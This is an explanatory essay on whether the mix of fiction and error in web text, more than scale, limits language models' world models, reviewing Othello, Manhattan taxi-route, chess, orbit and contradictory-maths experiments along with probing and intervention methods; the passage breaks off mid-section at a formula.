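# Does data quality rather than scale limit the world models of language models trained on web text?

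## The claim and how to test it

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Developers train these models in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, mostly uses text from the web, which mixes encyclopedia articles, lab reports and news with novels, fan fiction, satire and mistakes. According to one argument, this mixture limits what the models learn about the world more than any shortage of text or computing power does, and developers could repair much of the damage by sorting or labelling the text.

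### What pretraining rewards

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) likens pretraining to a game that Claude Shannon described in the mid-twentieth century, in which a player guesses a hidden passage word by word and hears the right answer after each miss. A language model is trained in a similar way on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The training procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable, where "right" means whichever token the author wrote.

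*Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of the same textbook, gives the formula for the penalty. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss is −log *p*, and pretraining minimises the average loss over the corpus. After "so long and thanks for", the chapter's example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.82 if the passage continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". The formula has no term for whether the text is true, so a correct guess made with the same confidence lowers the loss equally in a ghost story and a coroner's report.

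Scale means the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the amount of computation used in training. Jurafsky and Martin treat these as the main determinants of performance. They say that the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens for an amount of computation *C* each grow roughly as the square root of *C*, so four times the computation calls for about twice as many of each. A current example is Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab with 975 billion parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Willison, 2026).

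The square-root rule doesn't specify what the tokens contain. Data composition is the share of the corpus that comes from each kind of text. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, scores it separately from the size of the data. Outsiders don't know the composition of most closed models' training data. According to Jurafsky and Martin, open models rely mainly on Common Crawl, a series of snapshots of the web, supplemented by more carefully chosen material such as Wikipedia and books. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Fiction was a much smaller share of the whole training set.

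### What a world model is

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head can try out actions there before risking them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the current term to that proposal. Researchers still don't agree on what the term covers. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) distinguishes between a model used to understand the present situation and one used to predict what comes next. A workable definition that covers both, for a system that learns from text, is the internal representation of how things are and how they change that the system uses to predict text or choose actions.

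Such a representation can be crude or rich. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes four levels, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, with the solar system as the example. A look-up table stores fixed answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, shows where the planets will be tomorrow. A simulator can compute how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Fiction could do harm at one level and none at another. A novel that gives the wrong date for a battle might corrupt an entry in the look-up table without affecting the simulator, while many stories in which heroes walk away from explosions might do the reverse.

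Mitchell also points out that people build world models of imaginary places, so a detailed representation of Middle-earth is not in itself a flaw in a language model. It becomes a problem when it affects the model's predictions about Birmingham. The term "blurred" is useful only if it refers to something like this effect.

### The argument in five premises

The argument has no single author. Pieces of it turn up in forum threads, interviews and the introductions of papers, and together they run roughly as follows:

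1. Web text mixes fiction, satire and error with reports of fact.
2. The training objective rewards good prediction of all of it.
3. Many documents carry no explicit mark of which kind they are.
4. So a model that learns from the mixture ends up with a blurred picture of the world.
5. So sorting or labelling the text would sharpen the picture, without a new architecture (the design of the network itself).

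Fiction here means text whose author does not assert that the events took place. It differs from error, where the author is mistaken, and from lying. The popular misconceptions covered by the benchmark TruthfulQA are errors. Proponents of the argument tend to group all of these together, which may be a mistake, since a fantasy novel is usually recognizable as fiction, while a wrong date in a history essay looks just like the right dates around it.

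The premise about the objective follows from the loss formula, so it needs no experiment. The others are empirical. Nobody disputes that the mixture exists, though its proportions, counted in tokens, are worth measuring. The argument depends most on the step to a blurred picture, which does not follow from the earlier steps, because training with a loss that doesn't depend on truth can still produce a model that keeps true and invented things apart. The last step also has a stronger form, in which cleaner text improves the world model more than the same money spent on scale would. Someone could accept that cleaning helps but reject that comparison.

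A commenter on the LessWrong post *the limit of language models* put the claim bluntly, calling the training text "a babel of unreliable and contradictory opinions" and doubting that imitating all of them would yield a coherent model of anything except the nonsense on the internet. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a forum essay, develops the idea. It grants that language models contain implicit models of many subjects and many kinds of speaker, but compares them to an improv actor who changes character as the scene demands, and calls the result "a bunch of fragments". It gives the example of a bludger, a flying ball from the Harry Potter novels, and argues that a model that will discuss a bludger's kinetic energy probably has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality.

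A reader replied that the GPT-3.5 answer had placed bludgers in the Harry Potter universe, and that a physicist would happily answer the same question. That objection seems right, since working out the consequences of a fictional premise is a skill that people use without confusion. The same reader attributed false answers to a later stage of training, in which human raters may reward a plausible attempt over an admission of ignorance. If so, a chatbot's false statement is weak evidence about its pretraining text, and it would be cleaner to test a model that has had no later training.

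### Four things "data quality" can mean

"Better data" is too vague to test. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) scores text for pretraining selection on eleven dimensions in four groups, and it puts factual correctness in a different group from fluency and from depth of knowledge. The argument about fiction requires distinguishing between truth, informativeness, coverage and provenance.

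One example of false data concerns bixonimania, an illness that does not exist. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*, reports that the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server in early 2024. Chatbots later warned people about the illness, although the studies' results included the words "this entire paper is made up". This counts against the view that explicit labels would solve the problem. But a chatbot with web search can fetch such a paper when someone asks, so the episode may have little to do with pretraining.

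A cookie notice is true, but a model learns almost nothing from it after the first few hundred copies. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was objecting to this lack of informativeness when he complained that much of the web text in training sets is close to worthless.

Coverage concerns what the corpus leaves out. Jurafsky and Martin note that authors from the United States and other developed countries write a disproportionate share of training text, which tilts a model's output toward their topics and perspectives. This gap would remain even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Cleaning the corpus can widen the gap, because filters for toxic language often flag harmless text in African American English. Models trained on filtered text also become worse at recognising toxicity.

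Provenance is whether a document shows where it came from and what it was for. If a satirical news story is added to a corpus without its site's name, it loses the best sign that it is satire. The bixonimania papers had misleading provenance because they were posted on a preprint server, which suggested that they were real research.

A realistic novel rates differently on truth, informativeness and provenance. Its particular statements are false, but its general ones, about how a jealous brother behaves or what a wet road does to a car, are often true. Roland and So draw on the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher, who describes the characters of realist fiction as probable even though they refer to no one. A novel is much more informative about motives and conversation than about the boiling points of metals. Its provenance is clear when the whole book is present with its title page, but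 may be very unclear when a chapter has been pasted into a web page.

In an experiment that bears on coverage, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words from the context on both sides. One version learned from 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the version with novels guessed 63% of hidden words correctly, against 65% for the other. Yet on those same articles it did consistently better with words such as "you", "she", "could" and "know". The two-point loss could come from the smaller amount of Wikipedia rather than from the fiction, and guessing words is a loose measure of knowledge about the world. Still, the novels evidently supplied something that Wikipedia lacked, and a filter that removed them to make the data more truthful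 would remove that too.

### The case against the argument

Most sentences in a realistic novel agree with how the world works. Cups break when people drop them, and people who miss the last train get home late. Even fantasy tends to change a few rules and keep the rest. The forum post *quick thoughts on language models* uses gravity to argue that the web holds a great deal of text about things falling when someone lets go, and also text about the Moon, the International Space Station and Newtonian mechanics, from which a model could learn the general rule. Adding novels to this text mostly adds more examples that agree with the rule.

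However, fiction may misrepresent how often events happen, even when each event is possible. Roland and So looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had improved prediction most, and nearly all of them were turning points or climactic moments. Someone who learned about hospitals only from such scenes would know what a ward looks like but have a poor idea of how often unconscious patients wake up.

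Much other text reports reality directly. *The limit of language models* answered the "babel" comment by citing log files, research papers and industry reports, and argued that learning to predict such reports favours internal processes that capture the structure of what is reported. Tide tables are an obvious case, since predicting them in general requires some representation of the tides. It added that fiction usually differs from fact in style and presentation, and that language models at the time did not seem to confuse the two. This last point is one user's impression of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, as is the contrary claim that they do confuse them.

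The claim about style has more behind it, because a good predictor has to work out what kind of document it is reading. Write *k* for the kind of document. The best possible prediction is then a weighted sum:

p(next | context) = Σₖ p(k | context) · p(next | context, k)

Suppose half the documents on some subject are fantasy and half are reference works, and that at a certain point only two words can follow. One of them follows 90% of the time in fantasy and 10% in reference works. A predictor that ignores the kind of document gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.69. One that can tell the kind from the context has an average loss of 0.33. So although the training objective doesn't measure truth, it penalises blurring the two kinds of document together wherever the context holds a clue. Where the context holds none, 0.5 is the best that a model of any size can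 do, and a label could add information that scale cannot. Much of the dispute about missing labels depends on how often style and format fail to show the kind of document. This calculation describes an ideal predictor, and a real model with limited parameters may miss clues that are there.

Real models do infer the kind of document from very little text. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* shows how Ministral-3-8B-Base, a model with pretraining only, continued the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The model produced a username, a date in 2013 and a count of answers, as on a homework-help page, though the prompt didn't mention such a site. One output proves little, and it could support either side, since a model that recognises a homework forum will also reproduce the forum's mistakes.

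*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) turns this into a research hypothesis that truthful sources share some features and untruthful sources share others, so a model can infer which type of author it is reading and separate their statements without truth labels. In the paper's experiments with artificial arithmetic data, this ability depended on the structure of the training data, so curation could help. Another forum essay, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, predicts that models will recognise fabricated documents and learn from them differently.

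The writer roon took the opposing view on scale in 2022, saying that researchers used to obsess over clean datasets until many saw that "data scale trumps most other priorities". The Shanghai team, writing about models of the physical world, holds that data diversity determines a system's upper limit, and that architecture and computation only determine how efficiently the system approaches it. The team starts from this premise and does not test it. Diversity is also a kind of coverage, so the premise does not support removing novels. *the limit of language models* names two further limits that cleaner text would not change: the architecture and the large amount of human know-how that nobody has written down.

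Two kinds of experiment provide evidence on most of this. An ablation compares models trained with and without one ingredient, such as fiction, but otherwise in the same way. A probing experiment uses a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from a model's internal activations.

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Web text mixes fiction and error with fact | Counts by token find a substantial share of both | Counts find too little of either to affect training |
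| The objective rewards predicting all of it | True by definition of the loss | An added term for truth, which ordinary pretraining lacks |
| Documents often carry no mark | Readers and classifiers cannot tell the kind of document from the text | Style and format nearly always give it away |
| The model learns a blurred picture | In ablations, added fiction raises errors about the real world while the factual text stays the same | Errors stay flat as fiction grows, and probes separate invented from real claims |
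| Sorting or labelling would sharpen it | At equal size and token count, models with sorted or labelled text make fewer errors, and extra scale does not close the gap | The gain fades with scale, needs a new architecture, or costs skills that the removed text taught |

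## Measuring what a model has learned about the world

Researchers have no complete description of the world against which to check what a language model has learned, so they train small models on sequences from a closed world whose rules they know fully, such as a board game or a street grid. They then examine the model's output, read its activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output) with a probe, or change the activations and see how this affects the output. These three kinds of test often disagree, and several disputes about world models are about which test to trust.

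### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran all three tests on Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one opposing disc, which then changes colour. The model received each game as a list of squares, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next move. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another model, trained on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, even though this restriction removes a quarter of the game tree.

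Behaviour is easy to measure and is what a user cares about, but it can look excellent when a model has learned nothing. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example based on Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the grid is full, and a move is legal whenever its column has room. A model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of one in seven will predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A perfect score in every position would prove that a model had recovered the rules, but a nearly perfect score is much weaker evidence, since two different positions may allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal many turns later.

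Probes use the model's internal activations instead. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations alone, whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This comparison is essential because even random weights preserve some information about the moves.

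The linear probes failed because researchers labelled the discs black or white. As Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) explain in *MetaOthello*, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work well if each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. The information was already in the model, but in a form that nobody had looked for. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, warns more generally that linear probing "only surfaces what we look for".

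A network can also hold information that doesn't affect its output. To test whether Othello-GPT used its board, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then let the model continue. If the model relies on the board, its predictions should fit the edited position. Across 1,000 edits to ordinary positions, the model made an average of 0.12 errors (illegal predictions plus missed legal ones), compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have copied the right answers from its training games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later found the board layout in seven language models of different designs.

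Results in chess have been weaker. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and found that, in most of them, the board states that probes could read had no causal role in predicting the next move. Someone relying on probes alone would have wrongly concluded that those models used the board states to predict moves.

A successful intervention is the best of the three kinds of evidence that a model uses a representation. A failed one proves little, because the researcher may have edited the wrong layer or made the edit in the wrong direction. Interventions also test only the properties that someone thought to edit, so they can't show that the rest of the world model is sound.

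### The street map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to data composition. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and generated three sets of taxi routes, each route written as an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". The first set contained the shortest path for each of about 2.9 million real taxi trips. The second contained "noisy" shortest paths, which they computed after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic. The third contained random walks, in which a taxi picks a legal street at random at every intersection. They trained transformers, the network design behind most current language models, to predict the next turn.

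All of the models did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost 100% of the time, and the shortest-path model produced the true shortest route for 97% of trips that were not in its training data. To test the models further, the researchers defined two measures that compare whole continuations of a route rather than single turns.

The taxi's state is its current intersection and its destination, and this state determines which continuations of its route are legal. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each turn in the continuation a probability above 1%. The model has recovered the map if, after every route, it accepts all the legal continuations and no others.

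Compression is the ability to treat two routes to the same state alike. The researchers take two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, sample 30 continuations of one route from the model, and check whether the model accepts all 30 as continuations of the other. The score is the share of these tests the model passes.

Distinction is the ability to tell different states apart. Take routes *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to different states *q*₁ and *q*₂. Some continuations are legal from *q*₁ but not from *q*₂. Let *B* be the shortest of these, the ones that stay legal from both states until their last turn, and let *B*ₘ be the corresponding set according to the model. Then, with "\\" meaning "except those in":

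recall = |*B* ∩ (*M*(*s*₁) \\ *M*(*s*₂))| / |*B*|

precision = |*B*ₘ ∩ (*L*(*q*₁) \\ *L*(*q*₂))| / |*B*ₘ|

A model with low recall treats different places as the same, while one with low precision draws distinctions that don't exist in the real streets. The indifferent Connect 4 player has a recall of zero because it treats all positions the same.

| Training routes | Tokens in the corpus | Legal next turn | Position read by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
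|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.7 billion | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

For the last column, the researchers gave each of the model's turns a 10% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, and the model had to find its way from there. Even a 1% chance of such a detour cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%.

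The model trained on random walks learned more of the map because the walks cover more of the possible routes. There are about 21 million combinations of current intersection and destination, and for each one the shortest-path data contain a single next turn. Those data omit both legal turns that waste time and turns into buildings, so the training loss does not distinguish between them. Random walks take each legal street from an intersection about equally often, so a turn that never appears in them almost certainly doesn't exist. They also begin anywhere in Manhattan, whereas the shortest paths begin and end where real passengers did.

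Every route in all three datasets was legal, including the noisy paths, which used altered distances but still followed real streets in permitted directions. The large differences between the models therefore came from what the routes covered. The experiment can't show how including some impossible routes would have affected the models, but it does show that a model can learn a poor map from error-free data. It also shows that the usual signs of quality can mislead. Someone choosing between these datasets for a navigation company would probably pick the efficient routes and discard the aimless ones, even though those produced the better map.

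The random-walk corpus was nearly 40 times as large as the shortest-path corpus and was used to train a bigger model, which complicates the comparison. The noisy-path model is a fairer comparison. It had the same 1.5 billion parameters as the random-walk model and processed more text, yet it learned far less of the map. It processed about 8.4 billion tokens over five passes through its corpus, while the random-walk model processed 4.7 billion. However, its corpus contained only a third as many distinct routes, so a test with equal numbers of routes would be cleaner.

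The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 suggested that even this model had no coherent map. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by its routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether a few errors could explain these faults, they corrupted valid routes at the model's error rate and drew a map from them. That map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the streets.

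### A faithful map with unreliable directions

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the same random-walk model and reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They averaged the model's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave them one direction per intersection. By inferring the taxi's position from the closest direction, they identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on routes kept out of training. Other probes predicted which intersection a given turn leads to, with 89.2% accuracy on held-out cases.

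They then tested whether the model uses this map. In what they call a teleportation edit, they subtracted the direction for the taxi's actual intersection and added the direction for another intersection near the destination. They then checked whether the model's next turn was correct for the new location. The edit worked in 93% of 200 trial scenes, compared with 8% with the direction for a randomly chosen intersection. Across the whole map, it worked in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

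The team traced the errors that made the routes look as if they came from a broken map to the model failing to track its position. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in its activation space, mostly within 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap (this is called superposition). When the signal for the true position weakens, activity for other intersections can take over, and the model picks a turn that would be legal at a different intersection.

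This happened mostly on long trips, when the destination was still far away. States at least 60 moves into a trip and at least 20 moves from the goal made up 5.4% of states in the map-drawing test, but only 0.1% of those in ordinary training routes. So even the random walks covered these states poorly, and the errors clustered there. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on more such trips.

The reanalysis also changes the meaning of the compression score. The activations encoded the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs of routes that the team inspected, including the 94 that failed the test. The model therefore represented its position correctly when the test began, and the errors arose during the long continuations. When the team added the correct position signal after every turn, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success on a hard detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Much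 of the failure remains unexplained, or at least unrepaired by this edit.

A high compression score can also mislead. Early in the training of a smaller model, its compression score was 0.40, although only 1.8% of its test routes stayed on real streets. The model treated two routes to the same place alike because it made the same mistakes after both.

Beckmann and colleagues applied their measures to five models:

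| Training routes and model | Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | Street connections read correctly | Full set of legal turns recovered | Test routes staying on the map | Success on hard detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, 12 layers | 12.7% | 23.5% | 18.1% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths, 48 wide layers | 17.1% | 12.2% | 22.3% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, 48 wide layers | 99.6% | 89.2% | 99.4% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
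| Random walks, 48 narrow layers | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, 48 narrow layers, extra objective | 99.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The type of route made by far the largest difference, and the team calls data the most important factor. Both teams rank the datasets in the same order, though they disagree about how good the best model's map is. The models trained on shortest-path data learned a usable internal representation of the direction to the goal, but they knew the actual streets poorly.

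Architecture had a smaller and less certain effect. The narrow models, about a quarter as wide, navigated better than the wide one with a map of similar quality. But they went through the data six times instead of once, which may explain the difference. The extra objective in the bottom row, predicting the model's own next internal state, mainly helped with street connections. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the same shortest-path data to test prediction of several tokens at once.

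The 12.7% here and the 91% that Vafa and colleagues' probe scored on the same shortest-path model measure different things. The 91% is the share of positions that a trained probe read correctly, so busy intersections count more. The 12.7% is the share of intersections that a simpler method read reliably. In a separate comparison on this model, a trained probe read 92.3% of positions and the averaging method only 53.9%, yet edits along the averaged directions successfully changed the model's turn 35.5% of the time, against 20.5% for the trained probe's. A stronger probe can extract information in a form that the network uses less. Anyone comparing two corpora with probes needs to settle on one probe beforehand, because the choice could decide the result.

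Interventions have a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues also tried to test street connections by inserting the model's direction for an intersection, feeding in a turn, and checking which intersection became active next. The model with the extra objective had the best probe results for streets but did badly on this test. They therefore treat success on the test as sufficient but not necessary evidence that a model has encoded the streets.

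### Expert games and random games

The same pattern turned up in Othello. Li and colleagues trained one version of their model on championship games between human experts and another on random games. The championship model's error rate was 5.17%, compared with 0.01% for the random-game model. At best, the nonlinear probe made errors on 9.4% of squares for the championship model and 1.7% for the random-game model. Vafa and colleagues found a larger gap with their own measures. The championship model scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the random-game model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' choices, the championship model completed a legal game 5% of the time and the random-game model 97%.

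Li and colleagues describe the difference between championship games and random games as one of quality versus quantity. Championship games show better play, but experts avoid most legal moves, so their games give little evidence about which moves the rules allow. The random set was also almost 180 times as large, with 20 million training games against about 112,000, so the experiment can't separate the effect of covering more legal moves from the effect of having more games.

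Balogh and Jelasity's chess models help separate the effect of data quality from that of scale, because two of their training datasets are the same size, with 500,000 random games in one and 500,000 high-quality human games in the other. They had each model play opponents that always made legal moves, and counted the games in which the model made an illegal move. Among models with ordinary next-token training, the one trained on random games failed in 95.4% of games against an opponent that moved randomly, and the one trained on human games failed in 82.3%. When the opponent instead played the legal moves that the model itself ranked highest, the random-game model did better, failing in 41.9% of games compared with 51.3% for the human-game model. With larger datasets, the gap against random opponents widened. The failure rate was 67.3% after training on 10 million random games and 14.9% after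 training on 8 million games featuring a strong chess engine.

The taxi and Othello results support training on data that cover a wide range of possible sequences, but the chess result shows that random data don't always teach the rules better. Game length may explain part of the chess result, because a model that has learned to win should beat a random opponent quickly and have fewer chances to err. It's also possible that 10 million random games are too small a sample of chess, which has a much larger game tree than Othello. None of the models was sound, since all of them made some illegal moves.

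Coverage also includes the kinds of question that the data answer. Park trained models on seven tasks about the same 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The models saw code numbers for the cities, never their coordinates. All the training answers were correct, yet the tasks produced differently shaped internal maps. Distances gave thread-like structures, angles gave roughly flat sheets, and compass directions gave broken clusters. Models trained on two or three tasks developed more similar maps, even when they had no task in common. Models could not learn one task, deciding whether two line segments cross, on its own, but they could learn it alongside any other. For text, this suggests that several kinds of true description of the same thing may be more useful than many copies of one kind, which would be an argument for keeping novels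 as well as almanacs. This is only an analogy, though, because Park's tasks all describe one consistent world and novels don't.

### Clean orbits without Newton's law

If false and contradictory text were the main obstacle to a good world model, a model trained on perfectly clean data should do well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) produced such data by simulating 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws. They turned the planets' positions into 20 billion tokens and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation).

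Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton's law explains the ellipses and applies to other problems as well. Under this law, the force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at distance *r* is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*². To find out which kind of knowledge the transformer had, Vafa and colleagues devised an "inductive bias probe". They train the model a little further on a small new dataset in which each answer depends only on the true state of the system, then examine how the model extrapolates, whereas an ordinary probe reads activations. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should treat two systems in similar states similarly, but the transformer often did not.

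They also trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A reference method given the true masses, velocities and positions recovered the correct law every time, so the task was possible.

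The data contained no false statements, so they can't explain this failure. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute it to two choices in the model's design. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the tokens for neighbouring positions started out unrelated. In the released model, the best linear prediction of position from these tokens had an *R*² of only 0.86, and a network can hardly work out distances without accurate positions. On simpler test data, using fewer bins helped a great deal. Widening the network hardly helped, and adding training data helped less as the amount grew.

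The other choice was the length of the context, the stretch of past positions that the model can use. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added a little noise in training to keep errors from accumulating. With 100 past positions as context, the model represented the geometry of the ellipse almost perfectly. With only two, a linear probe could read the gravitational force with an *R*² of about 0.999, up from about 0.9. Under Newton's law, the present and previous positions are enough to determine the next one. The long-context model predicted better, however, so selecting by prediction error would have favored the model that represented Kepler's ellipse over the one that represented Newton's force.

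In their reply, Liu and colleagues used simplified orbits and ordinary probes, and did not show that their Newtonian model would pass the earlier team's test of extrapolation. Still, the two studies together weaken the idea that clean data are enough, because Liu and colleagues got their result by changing how the model received its input while keeping the physics in the data the same.

### What a test of the fiction claim should measure

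None of these experiments added falsehoods to the data. Chawla and colleagues' *MetaOthello* comes closest to adding fiction to a closed world, by mixing games with different rules. In one variant a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board. The game records don't state which rules apply, and many openings are legal under more than one set of rules. The researchers trained one model on 20 million games of ordinary Othello, and others on 20 million ordinary games plus 20 million games of a variant.

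The score on ordinary Othello fell from 0.995 to 0.991 or 0.992, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best possible prediction. The mixed models used much the same representation of the board for both games and handled the conflicts in a small part of the middle layers. The researchers could change which rules the model applied to an ambiguous opening by editing the activations there. This is encouraging for leaving novels in a corpus, but each variant follows its own rules without exception, and fiction is far less consistent. The score also doesn't penalize a model for being unsure which game it is in when an opening fits both, because the best possible prediction is then the weighted sum over kinds of document from the previous section. A test of the fiction claim should count that uncertainty as part of the harm.

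An equivalent test with text would keep the factual documents fixed and vary only the fiction. It would also need a comparison model trained on an equal amount of extra factual text in place of the fiction, to separate the effect of fiction from the effect of more data. The models should be pretrained only, and the questions should not hint that a story is under way.

Both taxi measures can be adapted to language. If two differently worded accounts describe the same kitchen accident, the model should predict the same outcomes. If the accounts differ only in whether a glass lands on carpet or stone, its predictions should differ. Some test questions should cover how often events happen, which fiction may misrepresent. Others should describe unusual situations, because all of the taxi models seemed competent until detours forced them off their usual routes.

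It would also be important to measure how far an invented fact spreads, and Park has a method for this. After training a model on all seven tasks, Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and taught them to the model through one task at a time. The model could use cities learned through distances only in questions about distance, but it could use those learned through angles to a considerable extent in every other task. An invented fact from a novel would do little harm if the model could use it only inside stories, but its appearance in answers about geography or medicine would support the fiction claim. Probes could then show whether the model internally marks the fact as belonging to a story, and editing that mark would show whether the model relies on that mark.

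A benchmark average would not show most of this. All three taxi models scored 100% on the next-turn test, but the share of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could read reliably ranged from 12.7% to 99.6%. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in large language models. GPT-4 solved all of their small seating puzzles, but its compression score was only 0.21, which means that when it was given the same information in two different ways, it usually gave inconsistent answers about what could still be true. That test uses only prompts, so it can't show whether the fault lies in the model's representation of the puzzle or in how the model uses it.

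Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average, which is a particular risk with fiction. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 100 concern physical events in unusual situations. If adding novels to the training data cuts accuracy on those 100 from 80% to 60%, the model loses 20 correct answers. A gain of a little over two percentage points on the other 900, perhaps because novels help with motives and conversation, would offset that loss. The average would stay the same, and a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that fiction made no difference.

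## Training on text that contradicts itself

The taxi-route, board-game and orbit data contained no false statements. Web text does, and it gives incompatible answers to many questions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, reproduced this on a small scale by training transformers on text that solves maths problems correctly half the time and wrongly the other half. The paper's first version, from March 2026, claimed that models favour correct answers more strongly the longer the false alternative takes to describe. The latest version, from November, withdraws that claim and two others because they failed under better controls.

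### Two kinds of wrong answer

One of the problems is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which equals 2x + 15. Krestnikov generated wrong solutions in two ways. A random error replaces one step with a plausible miscalculation, which might give 2x + 11, and the next problem gets an unrelated mistake. A consistent error applies the same false rule to every problem of a type. Under the rule a(b + c) = ab + c, 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the final answer is 2x + 5. This is coherent falsehood, false text that a model can predict because it follows a consistent rule.

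The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. In a second corpus, each problem appears only once, with either a correct or an incorrect solution. Neither corpus has a source, style or label that shows which solutions are correct. The main models have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, and later runs use models with up to 3.08 billion.

An ideal predictor trained on such text copies the frequencies in it. Suppose half the text gives the correct answer and half gives a single false one. If the model assigns probability *p* to the correct answer and 1 − *p* to the false one, its average loss is −½ log *p* − ½ log(1 − *p*), which is lowest at *p* = 0.5. If the false half is split equally among *n* answers, the best prediction is 0.5 for the correct answer and 0.5/*n* for each false one. A real model that favours the truth must therefore do so because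 of how networks learn.

### Why pairwise comparison misleads

Researchers usually test whether a model prefers correct answers by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the correct answer and one false answer. When the errors in the training text are random, this test favours the correct answer even if the model has no such preference. Suppose a model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each of five false answers 0.1. The correct answer wins all five comparisons, so the model scores 100%, although it has only reproduced the proportions of a corpus in which half the solutions are wrong.

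Krestnikov's alternative compares the correct answer *c* with every false answer *f*ᵢ that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(*c*) / (P(*c*) + Σᵢ P(*f*ᵢ))

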